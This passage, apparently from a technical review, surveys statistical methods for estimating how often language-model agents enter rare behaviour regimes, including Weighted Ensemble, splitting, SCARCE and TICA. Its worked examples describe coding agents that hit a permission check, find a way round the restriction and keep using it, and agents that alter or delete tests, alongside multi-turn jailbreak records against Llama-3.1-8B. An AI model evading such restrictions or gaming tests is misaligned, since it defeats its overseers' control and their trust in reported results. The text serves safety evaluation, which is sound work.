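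The researchers tested this on security mistakes in short pieces of code written by versions of Qwen3-8B. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of a direct count. They also applied importance sampling to the same judged outputs, so the work is a useful comparison of the two corrections.

Both corrections worked well on single expressions, where a mistake usually takes one form. On whole functions, importance sampling sometimes failed in the same way as in the example with disguised replies. One model made a mistake in about 1.2 of every 10,000 outputs, but none of its failing programs appeared in the amplified batch. Importance sampling gave an estimate of 1.3 per cent of the correct rate, with a 95 per cent interval of only 0.8 to 2 per cent of that rate. Extrapolation came within about a third of the direct count. For another target, whose failures mostly appeared under amplification,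 importance sampling was about a third too high and extrapolation was five times too high.

An evaluator without a direct count can't tell which of these situations applies. Reichherzer and colleagues report the extrapolated figure and use the weighted one as a cross-check. A large gap between the two figures is a good reason to distrust both.

Their method reduces judging more than it reduces sampling. On the single expressions, it needed about a quarter as many judged outputs as another version of importance sampling, but generated nearly as many outputs in total (50,200, compared with 56,100). It is therefore more useful when a person has to read each output than when the rollouts themselves use most of the budget.

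### From single replies to long rollouts

All these results come from outputs much shorter than an agent's rollout.

| Method | What the evaluator alters | Access needed | Correction | Reported saving over direct sampling | Outputs tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation steering | Activations | Model weights | Weighting | 10 to 20 times fewer replies | Single replies |
| Iterative Unalignment | Weights, by training | Model weights | Weighting | Over 800 times less compute at rates of 1 in 10 million or below, but a loss for some events near 1 in 10,000 | 10 to 50 tokens |
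| Logit Path Extrapolation | Token probabilities | Logits of two models | Line through several rates | Up to 30 times fewer rollouts for ranking prompts | Single replies |
| Amplify, Locate, Estimate | Token probabilities | Token probabilities of two models | Rate and slope from one batch | About 1,000 judged outputs where a direct count can take hundreds of thousands | One expression or function |

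None of the studies tests a long agent run. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with a simulated user but leave the experiment to future work. Pernice and Aranguri suggest applying their method to whole multi-turn tests but don't try it. Each method requires the model's weights or full token probabilities, so outside evaluators usually can't use any of them on a closed model.

Length alone is not necessarily a problem. If an alteration affected only entry into the regime, and raised the entry rate in the running case from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500, about 126 of 200 rollouts would enter the regime, with weights between 0.01 and 0.027. The relative error would be about 6 per cent. Direct sampling would need about 28,000 rollouts to match that.

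Real alterations are not so selective. They also change the agent's wording, the order of its commands and many other choices that have nothing to do with the regime. Each change multiplies the weight by a number slightly above or below 1, and over a long rollout these numbers compound. Suppose each step adds a variance of 0.01 to the logarithm of the weight, so that a typical step changes the weight by about 10 per cent. If the steps are independent, the variance after T steps is 0.01T and the logarithm is roughly normal. For such weights, the effective sample size as a share of the total is

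exp(−0.01T).

| Steps | Variance of the log weight | Effective share | Effective number out of 200 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 82% | 164 |
| 100 | 1 | 37% | 74 |
| 200 | 2 | 14% | 27 |
| 500 | 5 | 0.7% | 1.3 |

At 500 steps, 200 rollouts give about as much information as one. Half the total weight falls on roughly 1 in 80 rollouts, and a small test may include none of those. If the ideal alteration above also had this side effect, its relative error would rise from 6 to about 113 per cent. Running the unmodified model 200 times would give a lower error, 71 per cent.

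A variance of 0.01 per step is also optimistic. An agent's step may contain 200 tokens, and keeping the variance within 0.01 would mean changing each token's probability by only about 0.7 per cent. Yang and colleagues found that their method still worked well at 50 tokens, but a rollout of 500 such steps has 100,000 tokens.

An evaluator can keep the weights more even by altering the model for only part of the rollout. Angell and colleagues return to the unmodified model after the first few tokens, so every later ratio is 1. This suits single replies because the opening words often determine whether a model will refuse. It is less suited to a regime that can start at any step. Altering only the first 20 steps would keep the weights even, but all the extra entries into the regime would occur within those steps.

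If the judge can recognise the regime as it begins, the evaluator can restore the unmodified model at that moment. In the example, this reduces the relative error from 113 to about 57 per cent, which is slightly better than direct sampling. It also makes the measured dwell time more trustworthy. An alteration that makes a regime easier to enter may also make it harder to leave, so the dwell time in a rollout that uses the altered model throughout could be far too long.

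Another safeguard is to run half the rollouts with the unmodified model and treat all 200 as draws from an equal mixture of p and q. No weight can then exceed 2, because the mixture gives every rollout at least half its probability under p. The estimate is at least as precise as one from 100 direct rollouts, however badly the altered half performs.

Extrapolation may work better for long rollouts. The slope that Reichherzer and colleagues calculate is a sum over tokens, so irrelevant changes add to its error instead of multiplying it. If the log weights have a variance of 5 and 60 of the 200 altered rollouts show the regime, the slope adds an error of about √(5/60), or 0.29, to the logarithm of the estimated rate, which means an error of roughly a third in the rate itself. But this holds only if the line stays straight back to the unmodified model, and nobody has reported whether it does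 for long rollouts. Methods that copy or regrow unfinished rollouts, such as Weighted Ensemble and transition path sampling, avoid the long product of ratios because the unmodified model generates every step.

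## Branching rollouts part-way

An evaluator can also choose which rollouts to continue, without altering the model. In *splitting*, the evaluator copies the unfinished rollouts that seem closest to the regime, continues each copy separately, and divides each original's weight among its copies so that the total probability stays correct.

### Three unlikely stages

Suppose a coding agent can enter a regime only by passing through three stages. It fails a permission check, then starts looking for a way round the restriction, and finally finds one and keeps using it. If 5 per cent of rollouts reach the first stage, and 5 per cent of those at each stage reach the next, then

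p = 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125,

or 1 in 8,000. Three hundred direct rollouts give 0.04 expected sightings, so there is about a 96 per cent chance of seeing nothing.

To use splitting, the evaluator starts 100 rollouts and saves the state of each one that reaches the first stage. About five will. Copying each of these 20 times gives 100 continuations, of which about five reach the second stage, and the evaluator then does the same again for the third. If the counts are 5, 4 and 6, the estimate is

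0.05 × 0.04 × 0.06 = 0.00012,

and the evaluator also has six examples of the regime to study. No continuation is longer than a full rollout, so the 300 continuations cost no more than the 300 direct rollouts.

With five expected successes in 100, the relative error at one stage is √(0.95/5), or about 44 per cent. The squared errors of the three stages roughly add up, so the error of the final estimate is about

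√(3 × 0.95/5) ≈ 75 per cent.

Direct sampling would need about 14,000 rollouts to match this.

This error is too small because it is calculated as if the continuations were independent, when each group of 20 shares one history. Suppose that one in five of the agents that fail a permission check has a 25 per cent chance of going on to look for a way round it, and the others have none. The average is still 5 per cent. But if the evaluator has saved five states, there is a 33 per cent chance that none of them can lead to this behaviour, and the estimate will then be zero. The variation between states alone adds a relative error of about 89 per cent. Starting more rollouts from the beginning reduces this error, but running more continuations from the same five states doesn't.

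The evaluator must also know the stages beforehand. If some agents reach the regime by a route that skips the permission check, this procedure misses them and the estimate is too low.

### Weighted Ensemble

A more flexible version, Weighted Ensemble, keeps some rollouts going everywhere, even in places that look unpromising. Huber and Kim devised it in 1996 to simulate proteins binding to each other. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to generated text.

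Suppose an evaluator starts 200 rollouts, each with a weight of 1/200, and runs them all to a checkpoint at step 50. The unmodified model chooses every action, and each rollout keeps its weight. The evaluator then sorts the rollouts into bins using a *reaction coordinate*, a score or feature that estimates how near an unfinished rollout is to the event. The 10 rollouts in which the agent has failed a permission check go into a "promising" bin, and the other 190 go into an "ordinary" bin.

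Liu and colleagues then continue about the same number of rollouts from every occupied bin, in this case 100. They draw these at random from the bin's existing rollouts, with replacement and with probability proportional to weight. Each promising rollout therefore gets about ten copies, while many of the ordinary ones are dropped. They then split each bin's total weight equally among its new rollouts.

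| Bin | Rollouts before | Total weight | Rollouts after | Weight of each afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 190 | 0.95 | 100 | 0.0095 |
| Promising | 10 | 0.05 | 100 | 0.0005 |

All 200 rollouts then run to the next checkpoint, where the evaluator sorts and copies them again. After the last step, the estimate is the total weight of the rollouts that show the event. If three promising rollouts and no ordinary ones show it, the estimate is 0.0015.

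Suppose promising rollouts lead to the event 3 per cent of the time and ordinary ones never do. Then 200 direct rollouts give 0.3 expected sightings and a relative error of about 180 per cent. One round of copying raises the expected sightings to three and lowers the error to about 65 per cent, provided the ten promising rollouts are equally likely to lead to the event.

### Why any bins will do, and why some are better

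Let ψ(x) be the probability that an unfinished rollout x will end in the event. Now consider the weighted total

S = Σ wᵢ ψ(xᵢ).

Before the first step, every rollout has the same chance p of showing the event, so S equals p. After the last step, ψ is 1 for rollouts that showed it and 0 for the rest, so S is the estimate. The estimate is therefore correct on average if neither extending the rollouts nor copying them changes the expected value of S.

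A rollout with a 3 per cent chance of the event might have a 20 per cent chance 50 steps later, or none. But the average over everything the model might do in those steps is still 3 per cent, because the unmodified model generates them.

For copying, take a bin with total weight W and n places. Each place goes to rollout i with probability wᵢ/W and carries a weight of W/n, so the bin's expected total after copying is

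n × (W/n) × Σ (wᵢ/W) ψ(xᵢ) = Σ wᵢ ψ(xᵢ),

exactly what it was before. Since n and W cancel, the estimate is correct on average however the evaluator chooses the bins, as long as the choice uses only what has happened so far. Liu and colleagues note that earlier proofs for Weighted Ensemble don't require the next step to depend only on the present state. This matters because language models don't meet that condition.

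The variance does depend on the bins. Copying adds

(W²/n) × V

for each bin, where V is the variance of ψ among the rollouts in it. If all of them have the same chance of reaching the event, V is zero and copying adds no error. The reaction coordinate therefore doesn't have to predict the probability of the event. It only has to put rollouts with similar chances together.

Branching on a coordinate unrelated to the event is worse than not branching. If the permission check in the example were unrelated to the event, the uneven weights would make the 200 rollouts only as informative as about 110 equally weighted ones.

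### A test on toxic stories

Liu and colleagues tested the method on TinyStories-33M, a larger version of the children's-story model that Dorman and colleagues studied. They estimated how often the model would write something toxic after a harmless opening about a girl who finds a huge cabinet. Each continuation was only 20 tokens long, with a checkpoint every 4 tokens, and a separate classifier scored its toxicity.

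The reference probability, estimated from about a million direct samples, was 1.24 in 100,000. Each run of Weighted Ensemble used 14,336 samples, and the researchers repeated it with 40 random seeds. As the reaction coordinate, they tried the toxicity score and the model's internal activations, grouped into 12 clusters. The combined versions used activations to set the bins until token 8 and the toxicity score from then on. The gain in the table is the number of direct samples that one Weighted Ensemble sample replaces.

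| Reaction coordinate | Mean estimate per 100,000 | Standard deviation across runs | Runs that gave zero | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer averaged over all tokens, then score | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% | 2.16× |
| Layer 3 and final layer at the latest token, then score | 1.25 | 2.07 | 5.9% | 2.02× |
| Layer 3 at the latest token, then score | 1.19 | 2.93 | 8.8% | 1.01× |
| Toxicity score alone | 1.86 | 4.79 | 5.9% | 0.38× |
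| Random bins | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91.2% | 0.18× |

The toxicity score alone did worse than direct sampling. Liu and colleagues explain that the first few words of a story are rarely toxic, so the score can't yet predict which stories will become toxic. The activations can carry some information about what comes later. Random bins gave estimates that were correct on average but unreliable, since nine runs out of ten gave zero and a few gave values that were far too high.

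Even with the best coordinate, the standard deviation across runs is larger than the estimate itself, so a single run gives little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate. Reducing the relative error of one run to 10 per cent would take about 3.7 million samples, compared with 8 million with direct sampling.

The means are close to the reference partly by luck. The average of 40 runs with the best coordinate has a standard error of about 25 per cent, and the reference is based on only about 13 toxic stories. The gain of 2.16 is also uncertain, because Liu and colleagues tried many layers and switching points, and a standard deviation is hard to estimate when a few runs give very large values. The percentages of runs that gave zero fit a total of 34 runs better than the stated 40.

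The experiment also shows that effective sample size, a common check, can miss large differences in gain. Among the toxic stories, it was almost the same for the best coordinate (752) as for the toxicity score alone (751), although their gains differed almost sixfold. The calculation uses only the weights, so it doesn't reflect that many of the stories are copies with the same beginning.

Liu and colleagues compared their method with two that alter how the model generates text, including the steering method from Angell and colleagues. By the same formula, the gains of these two methods would be about 0.5 and 0.6. Both had to use 10,240 of their 14,336 samples for training, so a larger budget would probably change the comparison.

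### Jailbreaks and changed definitions

The paper reports similar tests of a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, on harmful requests, using five runs of 1,024 replies each. The reference probabilities come from 10,000 direct replies.

| Type of request | Reference | Mean estimate | Standard deviation across runs | Expected standard deviation with 1,024 direct replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.23% | 0.52 points | 0.50 points |
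| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 3.19% | 0.76 points | 0.60 points |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.31% | 0.07 points | 0.16 points |

Weighted Ensemble's mean estimates were closer to the reference values than those of the other two methods. But as the last column shows, direct sampling would have done as well or better on the two more common events. Weighted Ensemble had a clear advantage only on the rarest event, and five runs are too few to measure that advantage well.

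A more distinctive benefit is that the evaluator can redefine the event after sampling. Liu and colleagues set up each method to find stories above a high toxicity threshold, then lowered the threshold, which made the event more than six times as common, and reused the same samples. Weighted Ensemble estimates based on activations were within about 2 per cent of the reference, while the two altered-model methods were about 60 per cent too low because they had concentrated on the original event.

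Evaluators looking for unfamiliar regimes will often need to redefine the target behaviour after reading the traces. For example, they may start by searching for agents that alter tests, then decide that deleting tests should count too. With Weighted Ensemble, they can relabel the finished rollouts and add up the weights again. But if the broader definition includes behaviour unlike the original, few rollouts may show it, and the new estimate will be correct on average but imprecise.

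### Regrowing a rollout from a random point

Transition path sampling repeatedly changes one complete trajectory instead of running many side by side. Zhu, Trizio and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Sampling in the Age of Machine Learning*, describe the usual move in molecular simulation. The researcher picks a moment on a path that leads from one stable shape to another, disturbs the molecule slightly, and simulates forwards and backwards in time from there. The new path replaces the old one if it still connects the two shapes.

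A language model can't run backwards, so Dorman and colleagues cut each completion at a random token and regrow only the end. To favour unusual text, they multiply each completion's ordinary probability by exp(−λφ), where φ is a score of the whole text and λ sets the strength of the bias. They accept a change from score φ to φ′ with probability

min(1, exp[−λ(φ′ − φ)]).

With λ at −0.5, for example, the method always accepts a higher score, and accepts a drop from 12 to 8 about 14 per cent of the time. Accepting occasional drops lets it move from one unusual text to others. The model's own probabilities cancel out of the formula because the model writes each new ending as it normally would. The method therefore needs only the completions, and an outside evaluator could use it on any system that can continue a partial answer.

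The researchers gave TinyStories-8M a fixed opening about a rhinoceros and studied completions of 100 tokens. One score was the log-probability of the completion. The other was the automated readability index, which estimates the age a reader needs to be:

4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43.

For each end of the scale, the bias increased through ten levels. Each level covers a different range of scores, and neighbouring ranges overlap. The multistate Bennett acceptance ratio (MBAR) method uses the overlaps to calculate how much each bias distorted the frequencies, then weights each completion to undo the distortion.

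When both methods generated about 400 million tokens per score, direct sampling produced few or no completions in the tails. The biased samples gave estimates for events orders of magnitude rarer, with much narrower intervals relative to the estimates. However, doubling the length of the sampling runs changed some of the most extreme estimates by nearly their full size, so Dorman and colleagues claim only that the most extreme estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude.

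The search also found repetitive text, although its score didn't measure repetition. Many of the hardest completions to read consisted of one syllable repeated dozens of times, as in a character named "Trurururu". The repeated syllables form one very long word, which raises the characters per word. The model gave these texts a fairly high probability, since each repetition made the next more likely. They are miniature versions of a persistent regime, and the researchers suggest that counting repeated tokens could flag them early with little compute.

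Long rollouts are a much harder case. Cutting a 500-step rollout at a random point leaves about 250 steps to regenerate on average, so a limit of 100,000 steps allows 400 attempts. Dorman and colleagues used about 8 million per score. Each rollout also shares its beginning with the one before, so all 400 attempts could be variations on the same few histories. The acceptance rule also needs a score that changes gradually, because a score that stays at zero until the regime appears can't guide the search towards it.

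### Levels set by the data

In the three-stage example, the evaluator had to choose the stages, but *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the samples to set them. It builds on subset simulation, a splitting method that engineers have long used to estimate the risk of structural failure. Subset simulation scores a batch of samples, sets the first level at the score that the top tenth exceed, generates new samples above that level, and repeats until it reaches failure. Each level multiplies the probability by about 0.1, so an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 takes about five levels. At 20,000 samples per level, that is 100,000 samples, compared with Wang and colleagues' figure of 10 million for direct sampling.

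Subset simulation normally needs an expert to design the score. SCARCE replaces the expert's score with an embedding of each sample and a "ruler", a formula that measures how close the embedding lies to known failures. In a test with slightly altered images of handwritten digits, the average probability of misclassification was 0.4 per cent. The best rulers gave errors 400 to 500 times smaller than those of conventional subset simulation, which overestimated the probability by a factor of 2.4.

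For language models, the researchers used 40,320 records of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in which another model reworded its requests for up to 20 turns. They took embeddings of the replies from inside Llama-Guard-3-8B, which also judged whether each reply was unsafe. The best ruler was the direction in which the embeddings varied most. Its estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6 per cent on average, compared with 56.6 per cent for a ruler that had worked well on the images.

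The reference rates were uncertain by about 28 per cent, so the result shows agreement with them but does not establish an accuracy of 2.6 per cent. The events were also rare only because Wang and colleagues multiplied the attack success rate, which was 5 to 25 per cent, by an assumed share of attackers among all users, as low as 1 in 1,000.

There is a deeper difficulty with the correction they apply. The levels lead to a substitute event A, a high ruler score, rather than to a true jailbreak T. To convert one into the other, they multiply the probability of A by precision divided by recall, both of which they measure on labelled data. But

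precision/recall = [P(T and A)/P(A)] ÷ [P(T and A)/P(T)] = P(T)/P(A),

so the correction already contains the true failure rate in the labelled data. An evaluator who had those labels could calculate that rate without any levels. When the researchers moved to a different style of attack and kept the old correction, the error was about 42 per cent. It fell to 2.9 per cent once they measured the correction again on the new attacks.

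SCARCE also has a mathematical guarantee: if its estimate at each level is not too high on average, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that the running estimate never exceeds 20 times the true probability of the levels reached. This limits only overestimates, and an evaluator worried about missing a danger needs a limit on underestimates.

### Saving and restoring an agent

None of these studies splits the rollouts of an agent that uses tools, so the difficulties below follow from how agents work and have not been measured.

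To branch a rollout, as when starting late in one, the evaluator has to restore the agent's environment as well as its text. A snapshot of a virtual machine can capture what is on that machine, but each copy then needs its own machine. If two copies write to the same database, one can change what the other reads, and the continuations are no longer independent samples of the system's behaviour.

Outside services are harder to reset because the evaluator can't unsend an email or reverse a change on someone else's server. Replaying recorded responses works only while the agent repeats its original requests, and copies are useful because they do different things. The evaluator therefore usually has to use simulated services from the start. The estimate then applies to the system in the simulated environment, and a regime that depends on how the real service behaves may not appear.

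Restoring a state can also change the agent's behaviour. The clock may jump, a login may expire or a connection may drop, and any of these could cause the failed commands that the evaluator uses as a warning sign. The evaluator can check for this by saving and restoring some rollouts without copying them, then comparing the rest of each run with uninterrupted rollouts.

Copying also takes extra compute. If each step contains 200 tokens, an agent at step 300 has a history of 60,000 tokens. If twenty copies each process that history from the beginning, they process 1.2 million tokens before doing anything new, while their next 50 steps add only 200,000 tokens in total. The evaluator can avoid most of this extra compute by processing the shared history once and reusing the saved results for every copy. Weighted Ensemble also requires intermediate scores. With a checkpoint every 50 steps, 200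 rollouts of 500 steps need 1,800 of them, too many for a person to realistically assign.

### Copies that stay alike

Splitting works only if the copies diverge. An agent midway through a routine repair may have one obvious next action, so 20 copies could run the same commands for a long time. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.7, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.7 = 14.3, and the 20 copies give about as much information as 1.4 independent continuations.

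Wider gaps between checkpoints give the copies more time to diverge. Making the model's choices more random would also separate them, but it would change the system under test, so the evaluator would need importance weights to correct for it.

The evaluator should report how many of the original rollouts the hits descend from, because thirty hits from one ancestor are much weaker evidence than thirty from ten ancestors. The most reliable way to measure the error is to repeat the whole procedure, for example with five separate groups of 40 rollouts instead of one group of 200. The spread of the five estimates then includes the effect of shared ancestry, but each group has fewer rollouts per bin and is more likely to lose a promising line.

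### Regimes without an early sign

In the running case, the entry rate is 1 in 50,000 at every step, whatever the agent has done before. At any checkpoint, all the rollouts outside the regime therefore have the same chance of entering it in the remaining steps. No reaction coordinate can identify rollouts that are more likely to enter, and copying some and dropping others only makes the weights uneven. An evaluator should use direct sampling for a regime like this.

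A regime may have precursors, but an evaluator who has never seen the regime doesn't know what they are, so the more likely problem is a coordinate that tracks the wrong thing. Weighted Ensemble limits the damage because ordinary-looking rollouts still get a share of the places. In the earlier example, half of the 200 rollouts continued from the ordinary bin, and none had a weight more than 1.9 times its original value. Sampling from an altered model has no such limit unless the evaluator mixes in rollouts from the unmodified model.

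A first hit from direct sampling can show whether a precursor exists. Suppose one 500-step rollout enters the regime at step 260. The evaluator restores the rollout's state at steps 100, 200 and 250, and runs 20 continuations from each to step 500. This takes 19,000 steps, about a fifth of the budget. If the regime appears in none of the continuations from step 100, one from step 200 and twelve from step 250, something between steps 200 and 250 made it much more likely, and the evaluator can compare the trace before and after to find out what. If the regime hardly ever appears from any of them, the rollout probably entered it by chance, or the cause lies in the last few steps before entry.

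Whatever changed could then serve as the reaction coordinate for a later search. It might be the number of blocked commands or how often the agent has edited a test. Without access to activations, the evaluator could group the rollouts by an embedding of their text, which Liu and colleagues suggest for closed models but haven't tested. Zhu and colleagues explain that chemists often choose coordinates that follow the slowest changes in a molecule. An evaluator could similarly use a slow coordinate calculated from an agent's trace.

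## Reducing traces to a few coordinates

To find lasting patterns, the evaluator describes every short stretch of the traces with the same set of numbers. The evaluator then looks for a *slow coordinate*, a combination of those numbers that changes little from one stretch to the next.

### Windows

A *window* is a short run of consecutive steps treated as one data point. Windows make rollouts of different lengths comparable. With ten-step windows, a 500-step rollout becomes 50 points, a rollout that ends at step 320 becomes 32 points, and the whole budget in the running case becomes 10,000 points.

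A window of one step may be too short to show what the agent is doing, since a single edit to a test could be a legitimate repair. But a regime that lasts 50 steps fills only a quarter of a 200-step window. In *A Markovian dynamics for C. elegans behavior across scales*, Costa, Ahamed and colleagues (2023) chose a length by measuring how well windows predict what follows. They used recordings of 12 worms and described the worm's posture in each frame with five numbers. It takes a sequence of frames to show whether a worm is crawling forwards or backwards. They lengthened the sequences until extra frames no longer made the next movement more predictable, which happened at about half a second.

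That test used about 400,000 frames. An evaluator with 10,000 windows can more realistically try lengths of 5, 10 and 25 steps and check whether the same patterns appear.

Windows can also overlap. In the self-conversations that Lopez-Sola and colleagues studied, Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled a 14-message window that moved forward two messages at a time. Overlap gives a more precise onset time, but neighbouring windows share 12 of their 14 messages, so they look alike even if the behaviour doesn't persist. Non-overlapping windows are therefore safer for measuring slowness.

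### What to record about each window

| Description | What it keeps | What it loses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of actions | Tools used, failed commands, files changed | Purpose, since repairing a test and weakening it are both edits | Almost none |
| Text embedding | Subject and style | Small but important details, such as which file the agent deleted | One pass through a small model |
| Judge scores | The qualities the evaluator asks about | Everything else | One pass through a large model |
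| Internal activations | Possibly information that never appears in the text | Ready interpretation | Access to the model's weights, and a lot of storage |

If a step contains 200 tokens, a judge has to read 20 million tokens to score all 10,000 windows once. Judge scores also suit known behaviours better than unknown ones, because a judge that rates only flattery and hedging will not report altered tests. A judge can also misapply a well-defined label. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that a conversation winding down into farewells can resemble the last phase of spiritual bliss, because both contain short, repeated messages. They accepted the last-phase label only if at least four consecutive earlier windows had reached the gratitude phase or beyond.

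Activations need more preparation because a model produces a separate list of numbers for every token, and most of these numbers change quickly. In *Causal Graph in Language Model Rediscovers Cortical Hierarchy in Human Narrative Processing* (2023), 98 per cent of the dimensions had a correlation time below 2 tokens. Averaging over a window removes much of this rapid variation. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) does this before training a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that represents activations with a small number of active, often interpretable features. The features were trained on single conversation turns but also worked on whole documents. A version trained on turns and tokens together explained the model's behaviour better, by the paper's measure, than token features averaged afterwards.

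An evaluator can combine several descriptions, but has to put them on the same scale first. Otherwise a count in the hundreds will outweigh a score between 0 and 1.

### Removing the topic

Ko and Geiping used embeddings to map where conversations between models end up. They had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one speaker for a proposal and the other against it. Some debates were between copies of the same model (self-play), and others were between different models. A small language model turned each response into an embedding of 384 numbers.

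Embeddings mainly reflect what a text is about, so without a correction the map would separate debates about zoos from debates about corporate tax. The researchers therefore subtracted the average embedding for each topic:

xᵢ = eᵢ − (average of all embeddings on the same topic),

where eᵢ is the embedding of response i. Suppose responses about zoos average 10 on some axis and responses about tax average −10, while one model always scores 1 above the topic's average and another 1 below. Before the subtraction, topic contributes 100 times as much variance as the model does. Afterwards, only the difference between the models is left.

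This works because the models discussed the same topics. An evaluator who runs 200 different tasks once each has only one rollout per task, and subtracting that rollout's average can remove part of the regime. If the regime shifts windows by 5 units and lasts for 200 of 500 steps, it raises the rollout's average by 2. After subtraction, the regime windows sit at +3 and the ordinary ones at −2. A regime that fills the whole rollout disappears. Subtracting the average for a group of similar tasks is safer. If one rollout in a group of 20 contained this regime, the group's average would move by only 0.1.

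### Where the conversations ended

Ko and Geiping then applied *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. They fitted the directions to the self-play responses alone and used the first two as the axes of a map, so they could add mixed debates without changing the axes.

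On the map, the self-play conversations began close together and moved to separate regions, one for each model. The separation also held in the full 384 dimensions. By a basin separation score, the distance from each model's endpoints to the nearest other model's endpoints was greater than the spread of its own. The results were broadly similar when both speakers had the neutral role of "discussant", when the researchers repeated selected debates with three random seeds, and when they used a different embedding with 768 dimensions.

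For six of the eight models, the spread across topics at turn 1 is identical to four decimal places, which suggests that this turn is the opening message the researchers supplied. The common starting region may therefore reflect that shared message rather than any similarity between the models, and some of the later separation could be differences in writing style that appear with the first reply. But the models also behaved differently. A judge found far more commentary about the conversation itself from Claude Haiku 4.5 than from any other model (0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for Qwen 3.5).

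When two different models debated, each usually ended up somewhere between its own self-play endpoint and its partner's. Ko and Geiping measured this pull as

α = (m − a)·(b − a) / |b − a|²,

where a and b are the two models' self-play endpoints on a topic, and m is the first model's endpoint in the mixed debate. A value of 0 means that it made no progress towards its partner's endpoint, and 1 means that it went the whole way. Claude Haiku moved least, with an average of 0.27 over five partners. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.67, but it had only one partner, so this may not be typical of the model.

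The two-dimensional map can also mislead. In the full space, Gemini Flash's endpoints were 40 per cent less spread out across topics at the end of the debate than at the start, but on the map their spread grew almost sixfold. An evaluator should therefore use a map to choose what to examine, and take measurements in the full space.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues used the same embedding and PCA on 35 open-ended self-conversations. These had no assigned topics, so the researchers subtracted one overall average. The first component explained 8.7 per cent of the variance and partly tracked turn number, with a correlation of −0.48. The second explained 7.4 per cent and separated the bliss conversations from the others, with a correlation of −0.77 from turn 20 onwards. It also tracked which model was speaking. Since most bliss conversations came from the same few models, this component may partly reflect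 their writing styles.

The method picked out bliss in data where more than half the conversations reached it. A rare regime is much harder to find this way.

### Why PCA can miss a rare regime

Suppose one of the 200 rollouts enters a regime for 200 steps, which fill 20 of the 10,000 windows, or 0.2 per cent. Suppose also that the regime moves these windows five standard deviations along some direction. If a share f of the windows moves by d standard deviations, the variance in that direction grows by

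f(1 − f)d² = 0.002 × 0.998 × 25 ≈ 0.05,

or about 5 per cent. Any ordinary difference between windows that has slightly more variance than this, such as the programming language of the task, will rank higher. An evaluator who keeps only the first few components will probably throw the regime away.

Chance alone can also hide the regime. Even if all 384 directions had the same true variance, a standard result about random matrices implies that the largest component in 10,000 independent windows would appear to have about 43 per cent more variance than average. The regime would have to fill about 80 windows (0.8 per cent) before PCA began to pick out its direction.

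Projected onto the right direction, the regime would be obvious. If ordinary windows follow a normal distribution, only about one in 3.5 million lies at least five standard deviations above the average, and the regime would produce about 20 such windows in a row. PCA fails because it ignores the order of the windows, so it can't use that run.

### Looking for slow change

Chemists have the same difficulty with molecules, whose largest movements are often not their slowest. Perez-Hernandez, Paul and colleagues (2013), in *Identification of slow molecular order parameters for Markov model construction*, addressed it with time-lagged independent component analysis (TICA), which looks for the combination of features whose present value best predicts its own value a fixed time later. *What is the relation between Slow Feature Analysis and the Successor Representation?* (2024) traces TICA to 1990s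 work on signal processing.

The evaluator first subtracts the mean of each feature, then calculates two matrices. C(0) contains the covariances between features in the same window. C(τ) contains the covariances between features in one window and features τ steps later in the same rollout. TICA solves

C(τ)v = λC(0)v.

Each solution v is a set of weights that turns a window's features into one score, and λ is the correlation between that score and the score τ steps later. Because λ is a correlation, a large variance does not increase it. Suppose the choice of tool has a variance of 4 but changes unpredictably between windows, while the agent's caution has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 from one window to the next. PCA ranks the choice of tool first because it has the larger variance, whereas TICA ranks caution first.

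If the correlation decays exponentially, λ = exp(−τ/t), so the timescale is

t = −τ/ln λ.

With λ = 0.9 at a lag of 10 steps, t = −10/ln 0.9, or about 95 steps. By then, the correlation has fallen to about 37 per cent.

A score that perfectly marked the regime in the running case would have a timescale of

1/(1/50,000 + 1/400) ≈ 397 steps,

almost the same as the mean dwell time. The timescale therefore shows how long the regime lasts, but says almost nothing about how rarely it starts.

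### When the regime is rare

TICA can still perform poorly on the regime that fills 20 windows. Suppose scores in successive windows are unrelated apart from the regime. The regime contributes only about 5 per cent of the variance in its direction, so the correlation from one window to the next is about 0.045. The formula then gives a timescale of about 3 steps for a regime that lasted 200 steps.

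Perez-Hernandez and colleagues explain why the error is in this direction. With enough data, an imperfect coordinate can only give a timescale that is too short, so the coordinate with the longest timescale is the best one. But with little data, TICA can find combinations of features that look slow by chance. With 384 unrelated features and 10,000 windows, the best such combination would have a correlation of nearly 0.3, far above the regime's 0.045. With ten features, that correlation would be about 0.04, so the regime might just stand out. An evaluator should therefore start with a few well-chosen features, such as rates of failed commands and edits to tests.

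Another remedy is to replace the raw score with a record of only whether each window lies more than four standard deviations above the average in the regime's direction. This removes nearly all the ordinary variation, raising the correlation to about 0.79 and the timescale to about 42 steps. The evaluator must either know the direction or have a method that can learn such a threshold.

Chemists have developed methods that learn curved or stepped combinations of features. *Deep Generative Markov State Models* (Wu, Mardt and colleagues, 2018) describes VAMPnets, which use a neural network to learn a few coordinates suited to predicting slow changes. The paper's own method learns the probability that a configuration belongs to each long-lived state. On a simple test system, this method with four states was as accurate as a conventional model with ten.

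A learned method can still miss slow features if it is trained on the wrong objective. A *time-lagged autoencoder* compresses the present into a few numbers and uses them to predict the future. *Capabilities and Limitations of Time-lagged Autoencoders for Slow Mode Discovery* (2019) shows that its error depends on variance as well as correlation. A feature with a variance of 4 and a correlation of 0.5 reduces the squared error by 4 × 0.5² = 1, while a slower one with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it by only 0.81, so the network would keep the faster feature. Transforming the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance fixes this in the linear case.

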